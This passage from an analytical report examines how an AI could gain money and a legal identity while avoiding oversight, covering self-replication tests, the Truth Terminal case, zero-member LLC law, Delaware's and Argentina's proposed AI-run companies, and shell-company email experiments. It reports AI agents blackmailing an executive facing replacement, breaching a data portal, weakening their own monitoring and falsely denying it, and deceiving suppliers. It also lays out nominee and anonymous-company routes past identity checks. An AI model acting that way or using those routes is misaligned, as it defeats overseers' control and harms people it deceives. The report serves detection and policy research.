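Luna told Sherwood News that Andon Labs fully owns Andon Market. Andon Labs also employs the staff, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. The experiments never required the agents to get accepted as bank customers, which is probably the hardest stage for an AI acting alone.

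The UK AI Security Institute tested that stage more directly in *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks that an AI might need to complete to copy itself and survive. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled to pass financial firms' identity checks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023. These tests measure separate skills in controlled settings, and even the newer figure is a year old.

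An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can avoid identity checks. The best-known example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a large following on X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. An anonymous person later created a token inspired by the bot's posts. The bot promoted the token, and its market value passed $1 billion. People also gave the bot tokens, which made its holdings worth far more than Andreessen's grant.

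Humans steered Truth Terminal throughout, although reports often call it an AI millionaire. Its developer, Andy Ayrey, reviewed its posts and controlled the wallet, and someone else created the token. The case shows that people will give money to an AI they find entertaining. A misaligned AI could use this to raise money, but fame would make it hard to stay hidden.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

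An agent that can earn money still needs a reason to withhold it from its owners. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested how 16 models from several developers behaved in simulated companies, with access to email, when their goals or continued operation were threatened. In one scenario, an agent learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the agent few other options, so this is evidence of what models can do under pressure rather than how often they would do it. No real people or money were involved, and Anthropic has since reported reducing the behaviour in its models.

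The incidents disclosed in 2026 happened in real use. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. A few days later, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that two agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so.

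Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The Medicare breach, the weakened monitoring and the false tip show that agents sometimes exceed their permissions to finish a task, and that one agent gave a false account of what it had done. None of the three incidents involved money, bank accounts or companies.

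Misconduct over money has appeared mainly in business tests. Qwen's invoices are one example. In September 2026, Andon Labs also found that all three models it had newly tested on Vending-Bench deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in a different simulation, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to dictate a competitor's prices by making him dependent on it for supplies.

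Financial trouble may make this worse. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small, agent-run businesses that often went bankrupt. The pressure to recover losses changed which tools the agents chose, and the available options were often harmful, such as dealings on the dark web. A self-funding AI would face similar pressure whenever its income fell below its costs, which gives some support to Qu and colleagues' warning about agents drifting into fraud.

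In all these tests, the agents had been told to make a profit, and any money they made went into the business's own account. They were more like an employee who cheats suppliers to benefit the firm than one who steals from it.

### Secret accumulation

These experiments and incidents provide no evidence that an agent has secretly accumulated money for its own goals. That is mildly reassuring, but nobody designed the business experiments to look for this behavior. The sponsors owned the accounts, most of the businesses made no profit, and two of the tests lasted about three days, so an agent inclined to hide money would have had little to hide and few places to put it.

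The profitable vending machines offered a better opportunity, though in Project Vend a human still had to check each purchase. A proper test would give an agent more money than its task needs and real freedom to spend it, then trace every payment for months. It would also have to account for the agent possibly recognising the test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did.

Anthropic's first report on Project Vend raised the possibility that more capable AIs would have reasons to acquire resources without human oversight. Andon Labs has similar concerns, but in September 2026 it announced that it would open Pion, the platform behind its AI-run businesses, to outside users from a waiting list. Pion gives agents email, phone, browser and banking tools. Andon Labs accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring must be in place first.

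## Companies that software might already control under current law

In the experiments above, humans or their companies owned the businesses that the agents ran. But since 2014, some legal scholars have argued that US law already allows a company with no human owner or manager. If they are right, an AI could in principle have a legal identity without a human accomplice.

### A company with no members

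The argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of US company whose owners are called members. The members adopt an operating agreement, a private contract that sets out how the company makes decisions. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Shawn Bayern (2014) pointed out that an LLC can lose all its members in ordinary circumstances. In his example, a family's LLC passes to the surviving parent, and when that parent dies, the children have thirty days to decide whether to take over. Until one of them does, the company still owns the family's assets but has no members.

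Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law on which more than twenty states have based their own, an LLC can go up to 90 consecutive days without members before it dissolves. The act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change does not include this limit. Bayern concluded that a founder could write an agreement that removes the limit and then leave, and the company would continue without members indefinitely.

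Software can run the company only if the operating agreement commits the company to whatever a program decides. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, calls agreements "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that a contract can attach legal consequences to any state of a program that people can observe and prove to a court. For example, if an agreement commits a company to rent whichever server a program selects, the program's choice counts as the company's decision under the company's own rules. The program has no legal power to rent the server, but the company does.

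Ordinary businesses already give software this kind of control on a small scale. Bayern notes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that an owner's pay may depend on a formula that software calculates and no human fully understands, and that the result is still enforceable. Members who disliked the result could normally amend the agreement, but a company without members has nobody to do so.

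Bayern also offers two fallbacks in case a court rules that an LLC must have members. In the first, two LLCs become each other's only member and the founder leaves both, so each has a member, but not a human one. In the second, the members exist but cannot act. He imagines an LLC with 1,000 scattered members, where any change needs 990 votes. Twenty members have promised to vote no, so at most 980 could agree to a change.

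Only one state would have to permit such a company. US courts generally decide questions about a company's internal governance under the law of the state where it was formed, so other states would probably have to accept the company.

### LoPucki on crime

Lynn LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubted that an LLC could exist without members, but he accepted that the pair of LLCs would work, which alarmed him. He defines an algorithmic entity as one in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation, after its creator can no longer modify the algorithm.

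LoPucki expects such entities to have their greatest advantage in crime. The threat of prison restrains human criminals, but an algorithm has no body to arrest and can copy itself easily. It could collect a ransom in bitcoin without a company, but would need an identity to make much use of the money in legitimate business. A fake human identity would be fraudulent, and someone might discover it at any time. A company would provide a lawful identity, and customers are used to companies sending different people to meetings.

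Bayern argued that algorithmic entities add little risk, because software can already do the same things with one willing human. LoPucki replies that the human restrains the software, since nearly everyone would refuse to do some things, people fear punishment, and they can't be copied. An algorithmic entity could also spread its risk across jurisdictions. In one of his examples, ten jurisdictions are each 90% likely to ban such entities, so an entity with a copy in each would keep one copy on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 65%.

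The argument about crime is less convincing for an AI trying to accumulate wealth quietly. LoPucki acknowledges that an algorithmic entity risks the resources it puts into a crime. If the AI's goal is to gain resources, the threat of confiscation could deter it, and a lawful income would avoid that risk.

### Four weaknesses in company law

LoPucki describes four features of company law that leave governments exposed, the first of which is the number of available legal forms. He argues that algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of entity in most countries, not only LLCs. Corporations appear to be an exception, and *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* takes the law to require that their managers be human. LoPucki tested this in Delaware by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document replaced the board of directors with an LLC. The state accepted the filing and later an annual report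 that named no director, and in August 2017 it still listed the corporation as in good standing. The filing office's acceptance is much weaker evidence that the arrangement is lawful than a court decision upholding it would be.

A company can also put itself under another country's company law by merging or converting, without moving its business. Of the eight jurisdictions LoPucki surveyed, only China and Japan meaningfully restricted this. A ban on algorithmic entities would therefore achieve little until nearly every jurisdiction had adopted it.

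The third weakness is that governments, particularly in the United States, do not know who controls the companies they register. The fourth is that they compete for registrations, which helps explain why they have not fixed the third. In the mid-2000s, company fees and taxes brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A state that asked more questions would risk losing customers to less demanding states.

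### The detection problem

LoPucki would look for algorithmic entities by requiring every company to name its beneficial owner, a method already proposed for finding criminals. An algorithmic entity would then have to report that it had no such owner or falsely name a human. Investigators could check whether that person plausibly ran the business. They could also confront the person, and LoPucki cites the World Bank review of corruption cases as finding that front men usually confess.

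When LoPucki wrote, US registers contained very little that would help. A Delaware corporation involved several named people, but the law did not require any of them to know who the beneficial owner was:

| Person | Role | Who could fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporator | Files the founding document | A company service provider |
| Registered agent | Receives legal papers | A service provider acting for thousands of companies |
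| Communications contact | Receives papers from the agent | A nominee |
| Director | Appears in the annual report | A nominee |

A US corporation might keep a list of shareholders, but outsiders had no right to inspect it. Some service providers form "shelf companies" to sell later, and US law did not require them to record who bought them. Outside the United States, a company's director may be another company. In a 2006 FATF survey, 19 of 32 jurisdictions allowed this.

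Stricter checks by service providers would not solve the problem, because some providers will sell a company to a buyer who shows no identification, and a founder can avoid providers by filing directly with the state. LoPucki adds that missing ownership information would not make an algorithmic entity look suspicious, because the system did not collect it from other companies either.

He thought four legal changes were necessary: direct regulation of how developers program advanced AI, a ban on algorithmic control of companies, disclosure of beneficial owners, and automated, real-time tracing of international payments. He considered them difficult or impossible to make in time. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States. Even full disclosure would fail if the named owner were a convincing human. Payment tracing could still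 help in that case, because it doesn't depend on who is named as the owner.

### Would a court dissolve it?

Matthew Scherer made the main objection to Bayern's legal argument in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argued that a company with no members stops being an LLC under New York law, which defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". He also read the uniform act as requiring either members or managers to run the company. Both points rested on a broader argument that law exists to order human affairs, and that courts would reject as absurd a reading that removed humans from a company altogether.

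Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, replied that definitions are not enough to support that argument. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute provides for LLCs that temporarily have no members. The uniform act defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, which does not require a member to exist. Virginia lets an LLC begin without members and sets no default deadline for finding one.

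Bayern also argued that dissolution would not immediately end an LLC. A dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years. During that time it can still sue and be sued, and Bayern thinks an algorithm could manage the winding up.

Bayern has the better reading of the text on the 90-day limit. The official comment on the act's dissolution section describes its rules as defaults, apart from those on dissolution by a court or by the state. However, permission to change a deadline isn't clearly permission to have no members forever. A court could accept a shelf company that will have members once it is sold, or the family LLC that will have them once the children join, and still reject a company designed never to have a member. New York's statute allows 180 days or "such other period" as the agreement provides, and "period" normally means a limited time.

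Frank Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, takes a position between the two. The uniform act makes fraud, illegality and oppression mandatory grounds for dissolution, but not a lack of members, which suggests to him that legislators did not mean to rule out memberless LLCs. Yet he also describes entities without human managers as "likely prohibited", and considers their lawfulness beyond the 90-day grace period uncertain. That uncertainty seems justified, because Bayern has shown that the statutes leave room for a zero-member company, but not that a judge would let one continue once its purpose was clear.

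Someone would also have to bring a case before a judge could rule. Bayern imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and sue. He asks what legal wrong they have suffered, and whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money too. Under the uniform act, members can ask a court to dissolve an LLC for fraud or illegality, but this one has no members. The state can also dissolve companies itself, typically for unpaid fees or missed filings, which a competent AI could avoid.

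Even if Scherer is right about the law, the law would probably not expose an AI that runs an LLC. LLCs do not usually have to file their operating agreements, so outsiders have no easy way to learn that software makes the decisions. Someone could sue over the company's status only after learning this some other way.

In July 2026 Florida State University College of Law announced another article by Bayern, "Autonomous Organizations and the Decline of Anthropocentric Law," in the journal *Laws*. Judging by its title, the article addresses a broader question than whether one kind of company needs members.

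### No known example

No zero-member company run by software is publicly known to exist. BA 230 Corporation had no board, but LoPucki formed it and filed its annual report himself. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes students and staff exploring whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming LLC. Brensing (2026) reports that a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is being developed.

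This absence is only weak evidence, since such a company could look like any other in a register. But there are few honest reasons to create one. A developer who wants the profits would remain a member, and Bayern warns that forming an LLC does not protect developers from liability for harm they themselves cause.

Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood, which *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines. These laws may not affect Bayern's method, because its legal person is the company, not the software. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, found that several other states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses operated entirely through code. In July 2026, a Delaware committee proposed a new "Artificial Intelligence Company".

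### Why a nominee is simpler

If an AI formed a zero-member company, the bank and the IRS would still ask for a responsible person, and the company would have no human it could truthfully name. It would probably be refused if it left the space blank, and if it named someone with no real control, it would still be using a nominee.

An AI with a human nominee needs only a conventional LLC, with the nominee as its one member, signing the forms and following instructions. Bayern observes that one cooperating human can give software most of what a zero-member company would, but he considers the arrangement fragile because the member can rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the money.

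The main practical difference is that a zero-member company would protect the AI from its human helper, and a company with a nominee owner would not. The zero-member company would hide the AI no better from anyone else. A company with a nominee would list an ordinary owner on every form, so an investigator who searched only for companies without members would miss it.

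## The 2026 proposals for companies run by AI

In 2026, two governments proposed new kinds of company designed to be run openly by software. Supporters expect the proposals to bring AI-run businesses under supervision, while critics expect them to make those businesses impossible to punish. An AI could hide behind a nominee's ordinary company without any change in the law.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

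*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a Delaware General Assembly draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and set up a temporary trial of it. An AIC's manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes decisions and acts towards predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". If the company loses its agent, its owner has 30 days to appoint another and must run the business in the meantime. The company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it.

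An AIC would have exactly one member, which could be an individual or one of several kinds of Delaware company, but not another AIC. Unlike a zero-member company, it would dissolve if it lost that member. During the trial, however, the member could not be an individual, because only an "entity" can apply, the applicant must become the member, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. The draft does require the member to choose a living person, called a "member representative", to act for it. The representative doesn't have to own any of the business or understand what the agent is doing, so a nominee could fill the role.

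The trial is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme that exempts firms from specified rules while they test something new. It would run for 30 months, and each company would have 24 months to finish its test. A committee including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would decide on applications, normally within 30 days. Applicants would have to describe the risks, disclose the criminal convictions of key staff, prove they had enough capital, and swear that they could shut the agent down. An AIC could trade only with other organisations, because the definition of a trading partner excludes individuals. It would have to tell each trading partner who its member was.

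The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the member was breaking the law or that the company was departing from its stated purpose. The member could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary of State also chairs.

An investigator would gain most from the rules on records. The agent must keep a signed record of every action. The member must keep the business's records, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the trial. The Secretary of State could ask for them at any time. Investigators of a conventional shell company rarely get such complete records, since the instructions behind it may be held by a service provider abroad.

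The public would see much less. Records that officials obtain through the trial would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that this exemption raises questions about accountability. Officials could share the records with federal agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries, but a journalist would have to rely on the certificate of formation. This lists the company's name, its member, its purpose, its registered office and its registered agent (the local firm that receives legal papers), and confirms that an AI runs it. The draft forbids any other information on the certificate, so if the member is an LLC, the certificate names no human owner. The registered agent would hold the representative's contact details.

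The member would generally not be liable for the AIC's debts. The law of agency can make people liable for what others do on their behalf, but the member would not be liable under it for the AIC's actions if the AIC had enough capital at the time, including a minimum amount of cash set by the Secretary of State. The member would lose its protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's purpose. The draft also presumes that an agent intends its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, so a claimant would not have to begin by proving what the software intended.

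Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the member's protection is too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 26 October, James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents about the plan, and for details of any safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the draft in the state legislature. TechSpot cites a report by the local news outlet Spotlight Delaware that it would probably be introduced in 2027.

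Comer had an obvious reason to ask about industry. The Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, presented the plan publicly with John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes them as the official who would run the scheme and the founder of the firm building it. Delaware also has a financial interest, because company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, roughly a third of its revenue. Competition for registrations, which worried LoPucki, could therefore make it harder for the state to keep the trial's strict conditions in a permanent law.

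### Argentina's non-human corporation

President Javier Milei sent Argentina's Senate a bill for AI-operated businesses in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). AI agents or robots would run these "non-human corporations". The companies could sign contracts and hold assets, and they would not need human shareholders.

Humans would still have to take part in Argentina's proposed AI-run companies, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*. The most autonomous version is modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation, a body whose rules run as software on a blockchain. Even this version needs a human legal representative, who binds the company whenever an act requires a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations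 at formation.

Claimants can recover only what the promoter owns, which limits how much stricter unlimited liability is than Delaware's rule. An AI could recruit a promoter with no savings, just as launderers recruit nominees who are short of money. If the liability covers only obligations from the time of formation, it would also do little about harm the company causes years later. The representative may be more useful to an investigator, because the company would keep needing that person's signature. The bill was before Congress in July 2026, and press coverage still described it as a proposal in December.

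### The case for a registered form

Supporters argue that AI-run businesses will exist whatever the law says. In a Fortune commentary, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) warn that if the United States does not offer such businesses a legal form that holds them accountable, they will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. They argue that officials in Delaware could observe these businesses and hold them to account. Nay also co-wrote a 2023 article in *Science* arguing that several states' laws do not clearly stop an AI from running a company. If that is right, refusing to create AICs would not prevent AI-run companies, and officials would know less about the ones that formed.

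Arbel and colleagues propose a more ambitious form, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", owned by identified humans and run by AIs. Every act would need a digital certificate unique to the company, and without it the company would not legally have acted. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then grant narrower permissions to other AIs. One AI might be allowed to buy server time but not take out a loan, for example.

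They illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI speed up their home internet connection, and the AI creates seventeen copies of itself and enlists other companies' systems. Three months later, two FBI agents tell the user that their network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and nobody can determine which one authorised the connection.

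The certificate would provide thin identity, which links each action to a human. Arbel and colleagues think the law also needs thick identity, which means sorting AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. A penalty deters an AI only if it affects that AI's goals. If one AI breaks the law and a court fines an unrelated AI, the first has no reason to change.

They expect thick identity to emerge from competition. AIs need money and computing power to pursue their goals, and A-corps would own both. A manager that gave broad permissions to an AI with different goals could lose the company's assets to it, so managers would share control cautiously and audit their subordinates. Companies that did this badly would run out of money and close. Each surviving company would behave like a single agent with one set of goals. Even if none of their AIs cared about obeying the law, these companies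 would avoid causing harm because paying damages would use up resources they needed.

This argument gives little protection against quiet accumulation, because saving money is legal. An A-corp that built up computing power for goals its owner did not share would be responding to the incentives that Arbel and colleagues describe. Competition might favour it over companies that paid their profits to their owners. The owner's name would be attached to every transaction, but someone would still have to notice that the spending made no sense for the owner. The argument also depends on AIs wanting resources strongly enough to fear losing them, which is the disputed premise of instrumental convergence.

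Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three people who proposed the A-corp, go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that humans and AIs are by default in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering the other, even though this greatly harms both. Giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue could change this. The same reasoning suggests that an AI able to own things lawfully would have less reason to hide them, though it might still do so if humans would object to how it planned to use them.

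### Companies that copy themselves

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argue against such companies, which they call machine corporations or "M-corps". Markovic (2026) summarises their scenario in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. Thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already permits decentralised autonomous organisations, and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them.

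Like LoPucki's algorithmic entities, an M-corp could not go to prison. It would risk only a fine or, at worst, dissolution, which could give it an advantage over human-run competitors. The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised a similar objection to Milei's plan, asking what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. The usual legal answer, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), is to trace an AI's actions back to legal persons, and through them to humans.

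*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats AI-run corporations as less of a concern because a government can dissolve the corporations it creates. But dissolution ends only the legal person. The software can keep running, and the assets may already belong to a sister company in another country. Delaware's draft partly addresses this by requiring applicants to swear that they can terminate the agent. The draft would also make it hard to build a swarm within the trial, since officials approve each test separately and no AIC can own another. An AIC could still own ordinary companies, however, if this fits its purpose. None of these conditions would apply in the Marshall Islands.

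The scenario begins after regulators have found an M-corp, so it is more about enforcement than detection. A group of companies that filed many lawsuits and moved its money quickly would draw attention to its other members. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would probably give up the company under suspicion and leave the rest alone.

Hoel and Aguirre want the law to require that each company have a known person who genuinely controls it and answers for its conduct. They also propose:

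- a national registry of AI agents, with IDs like licence plates that connect each agent to a human supervisor;
- a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read, and more liability for developers whose opaque agents cause harm;
- updated FATF standards that could cut M-corps off from banks.

The rule on readable reasoning is meant to make intent easier to prove. Proving a company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended, but the evidence of an M-corp's intentions might be somewhere in millions or billions of documents. Delaware's presumption of intent would reduce this problem for its own AICs. California has barred a related defense since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot answer a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

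Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. This is the most important gap for a hidden AI. Requiring the human to have "real control" is stricter than Delaware's requirement for a representative, but a bank or registrar would find it hard to check from a form. A well-briefed nominee could describe the business convincingly and approve each decision the AI recommended.

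### An owner that cannot pay

Even when a company truthfully names its owner, there may be nobody worth suing. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson considers "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can usefully trace to an accountable person or institution. One example is an agent controlled by a shell company that has an owner on record but no money to pay claims.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Liability deters an actor only up to the value of the assets a court can seize. For a company that cares only about money, breaking a rule is a bad bet when

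$$p \times \min(F, A) > g$$

where p is the chance of a penalty, F is the penalty, A is the value of the assets within reach, and g is the gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach would earn $20,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $500,000 penalty. A company with $1 million within reach expects to lose $50,000, so the breach doesn't pay. A company that keeps only $50,000 within reach expects to lose $5,000, so it does. Raising the penalty to $5 million would make no difference to the second company. Hoel and Aguirre's sister companies exploit the same weakness, because each transfer reduces A.

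Delaware's capital rule only partly addresses this. Suppose the minimum were $50,000 and an AIC with no other assets caused a $2 million loss. Creditors could take the $50,000 and enforce the member's duty to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, but if the member were an empty LLC, they would collect nothing from it. An applicant must prove that it has enough capital itself when it applies, but the draft does not expressly require it to keep that money afterwards. Victims who expect to recover nothing have little reason to sue, and without a lawsuit, records that might expose the AI could remain undisclosed.

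Pearson considers requiring agents to hold assets they could lose, but finds several difficulties. An untethered agent could deposit capital at registration only if it had already made money outside the system or could borrow the deposit. An agent's books may leave out much of what it owns or owes. An agent could also pay a person to open an account for it and serve as a legal and financial shield. A-corps have a related gap because they assume an identifiable human owner, which an untethered agent does not have.

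### Better view or better cover?

The proposals differ considerably in what they would reveal about an AI-run company.

| Legal form | What an investigator could learn | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware AIC | That an AI runs it, its purpose, its member, its representative, and the agent's inputs and outputs | Who owns the member |
| Argentine non-human corporation | Who its human representative and promoter are | Whether either has any real control |
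| A-corp | The human owner behind every certified act | Anything its AIs do without the certificate |
| Ordinary LLC with a nominee | The nominee's name, from the bank or tax office | That an AI makes the decisions |

The gap in Delaware's row would be fairly easy to close. The draft's minimum application form has no question about who ultimately owns the applicant, but the committee could add one. This matters because the member could be the last company in a chain like Alder's, in which case the trial would document the agent's conduct very well without reliably identifying who benefits from it.

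A misaligned AI would still have little reason to choose an AIC. An ordinary LLC has no label identifying it as AI-run, no committee to satisfy and no duty to save the agent's inputs and outputs. The AIC mainly offers legal certainty and protection for its owner, which would appeal to a developer with a business to defend. The trial would therefore attract the operators most willing to accept scrutiny. Pearson similarly expects registration in general to cover mostly agents that were already law-abiding.

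Voluntary registration could still help investigators indirectly. Officials would learn what the payments, contracts and working hours of an AI-run business normally look like, and could check for the same patterns in companies that claim to have human managers. But lawful AI-run companies could also help a hidden AI avoid suspicion. A supplier or bank might now be suspicious of a company where nobody ever answers the phone, but that will seem normal if lawful AI-run companies become common.

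Arbel and colleagues consider voluntary adoption insufficient and discuss legal mandates. If the law required every AI-run company to register, running one secretly would itself be a breach, even if all its income were lawful. Investigators would no longer need to find a crime behind the money, which is the main difficulty in such cases. Delaware's draft does not require this, because it leaves ordinary LLCs as they are.

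Pearson describes a way to enforce such a rule, suggested by Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Maritime law treats any ship without a nationality as suspect, and companies could similarly refuse to serve any agent that could not show a registration. Pearson would start with sellers of computing power, since no agent can run without it. Some agents would still evade the rule by using stolen credentials, privately owned hardware or a seller that ignored it. An agent that rented its servers through a human nominee would need none of these, because the seller would think it was dealing with a person.

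## Experiments in buying an anonymous company by email

An AI that wanted an ordinary company would probably start by emailing a company service provider. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, have tested how providers respond when a stranger writes to ask for a confidential company. They posed as fictitious clients and dealt with real providers only in writing, without telling them about the study. A remote AI would be in roughly the same position.

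### Twenty-one invented consultants

*Global Shell Games* describes an experiment in which Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, mostly in 2011 and 2012. No official list of providers exists, so they searched Google for firms in every country, and nearly half of those they found were in the United States. They wrote as 21 fictitious consultants. Each wanted a company in order to pay less tax, limit liability and keep business confidential, and nearly all asked what identity documents the provider would need. International rules allow these aims, but a provider breaks the rules if it supplies the company without establishing who the client is.

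The researchers then randomly varied which email each provider received. In the baseline email, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. A "corruption" client came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement. A "terrorism" client was a citizen of a country such as Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other emails kept the low-risk consultant but added a sentence that mentioned FATF's identification rule, warned of penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute any systematic difference in the replies to the wording.

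They sorted the results into five groups:

- **Compliant:** the provider asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, usually a notarised scan of a passport.
- **Partly compliant:** it asked for identification but did not require a certified copy.
- **Non-compliant:** it offered the company without asking for any identification.
- **Refusal:** it turned the client down.
- **No response.**

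About 60% of the emails got no response. Of the replies, 27% were refusals, 25% were compliant, 26% were partly compliant and 22% were non-compliant. One provider offered a client with the terrorism profile an anonymous company for an extra $25.

To show how easy it would be to buy an untraceable company, Findley and colleagues calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a client must approach to get an offer that requires no identification. It is 1 divided by the non-compliance rate. About 8.7% of all emails in the experiment led to such an offer, so the count was between 11 and 12. If providers decide independently, the chance of at least one such offer from n emails is

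$$1-(1-p)^n$$

where p is the non-compliance rate. At 8.7%, 25 emails give a 90% chance of success, and 100 make it almost certain. The checkpoint failed less than a tenth of the time, but that offers little protection when a client can keep trying for almost nothing. A human criminal might find writing to 100 providers tedious, but an AI agent would not.

### Tax havens and rich countries

Providers in tax havens followed the rules much more often than providers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. To get an offer without identification, a client would have to approach more than 25 providers in tax havens, about 12 in developing countries, and only about 10 in the OECD.

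The United States did especially badly. Most US providers ignored the emails, but over 40% of those that replied required no documents. Only ten of the 1,722 US providers sampled asked for certified identification. Providers in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada were among the most likely to sell an untraceable company, and are also the most likely to sell to foreigners. A radio journalist got the same result on a small scale in 2012, according to Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*. A firm in Belize checked the journalist's identity before forming a company called Unbelizable, while one in Delaware supplied "Delawho?" without asking any questions.

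Pressure from abroad may explain why tax havens did better. Allred, Findley and colleagues point out in *Anonymous shell companies* (2017) that forming companies is important to these small economies and that an international blacklisting could ruin the trade. The United States helped write the rules and has less to fear from them. Domestic regulation also seems to matter. Several countries that regulated service providers had near-perfect records in the experiment, and Zimmerman adds in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that compliance was highest where governments also audited providers. Some poor countries manage this, so cost is probably not what stops rich ones.

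Allred and colleagues analysed the emails from low-risk clients to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Their results complicate the earlier finding that providers in developing countries complied at least as well as those in rich ones. In developing countries, 9.6% of emails led to a request for certified identification, compared with 13.3% in the OECD and 36.5% in tax havens. But providers in developing countries were also less likely than OECD providers to ask for nothing (7.9% against 13.1%).

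Whether an AI can produce a convincing passport scan determines which of these measures matters more for it. Findley and colleagues note that uncertified documents are easier to fake. If a client could satisfy every provider that accepts them, about a quarter of all emails would succeed, and Allred and colleagues say this would take four attempts on average. Certification is a bigger obstacle because someone normally has to show the original document to a notary or lawyer.

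FATF's ratings of a country's rules poorly predict how well its providers comply. When Allred and colleagues compared the ratings with their own results, the rating for transparency of company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in providers' compliance, and the ratings for customer checks explained almost none. In a later survey, about 70% of firms did not know the global standards existed.

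### Warnings, bribes and suspicious clients

The international rules tell providers to look harder at riskier clients. Findley and colleagues' results for providers mostly outside the United States show how little the client's profile changed the outcome:

| Client | No response | Refusal | Certified ID | Uncertified ID | No ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
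| Mentions FATF's rule | 48.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 9.0% |
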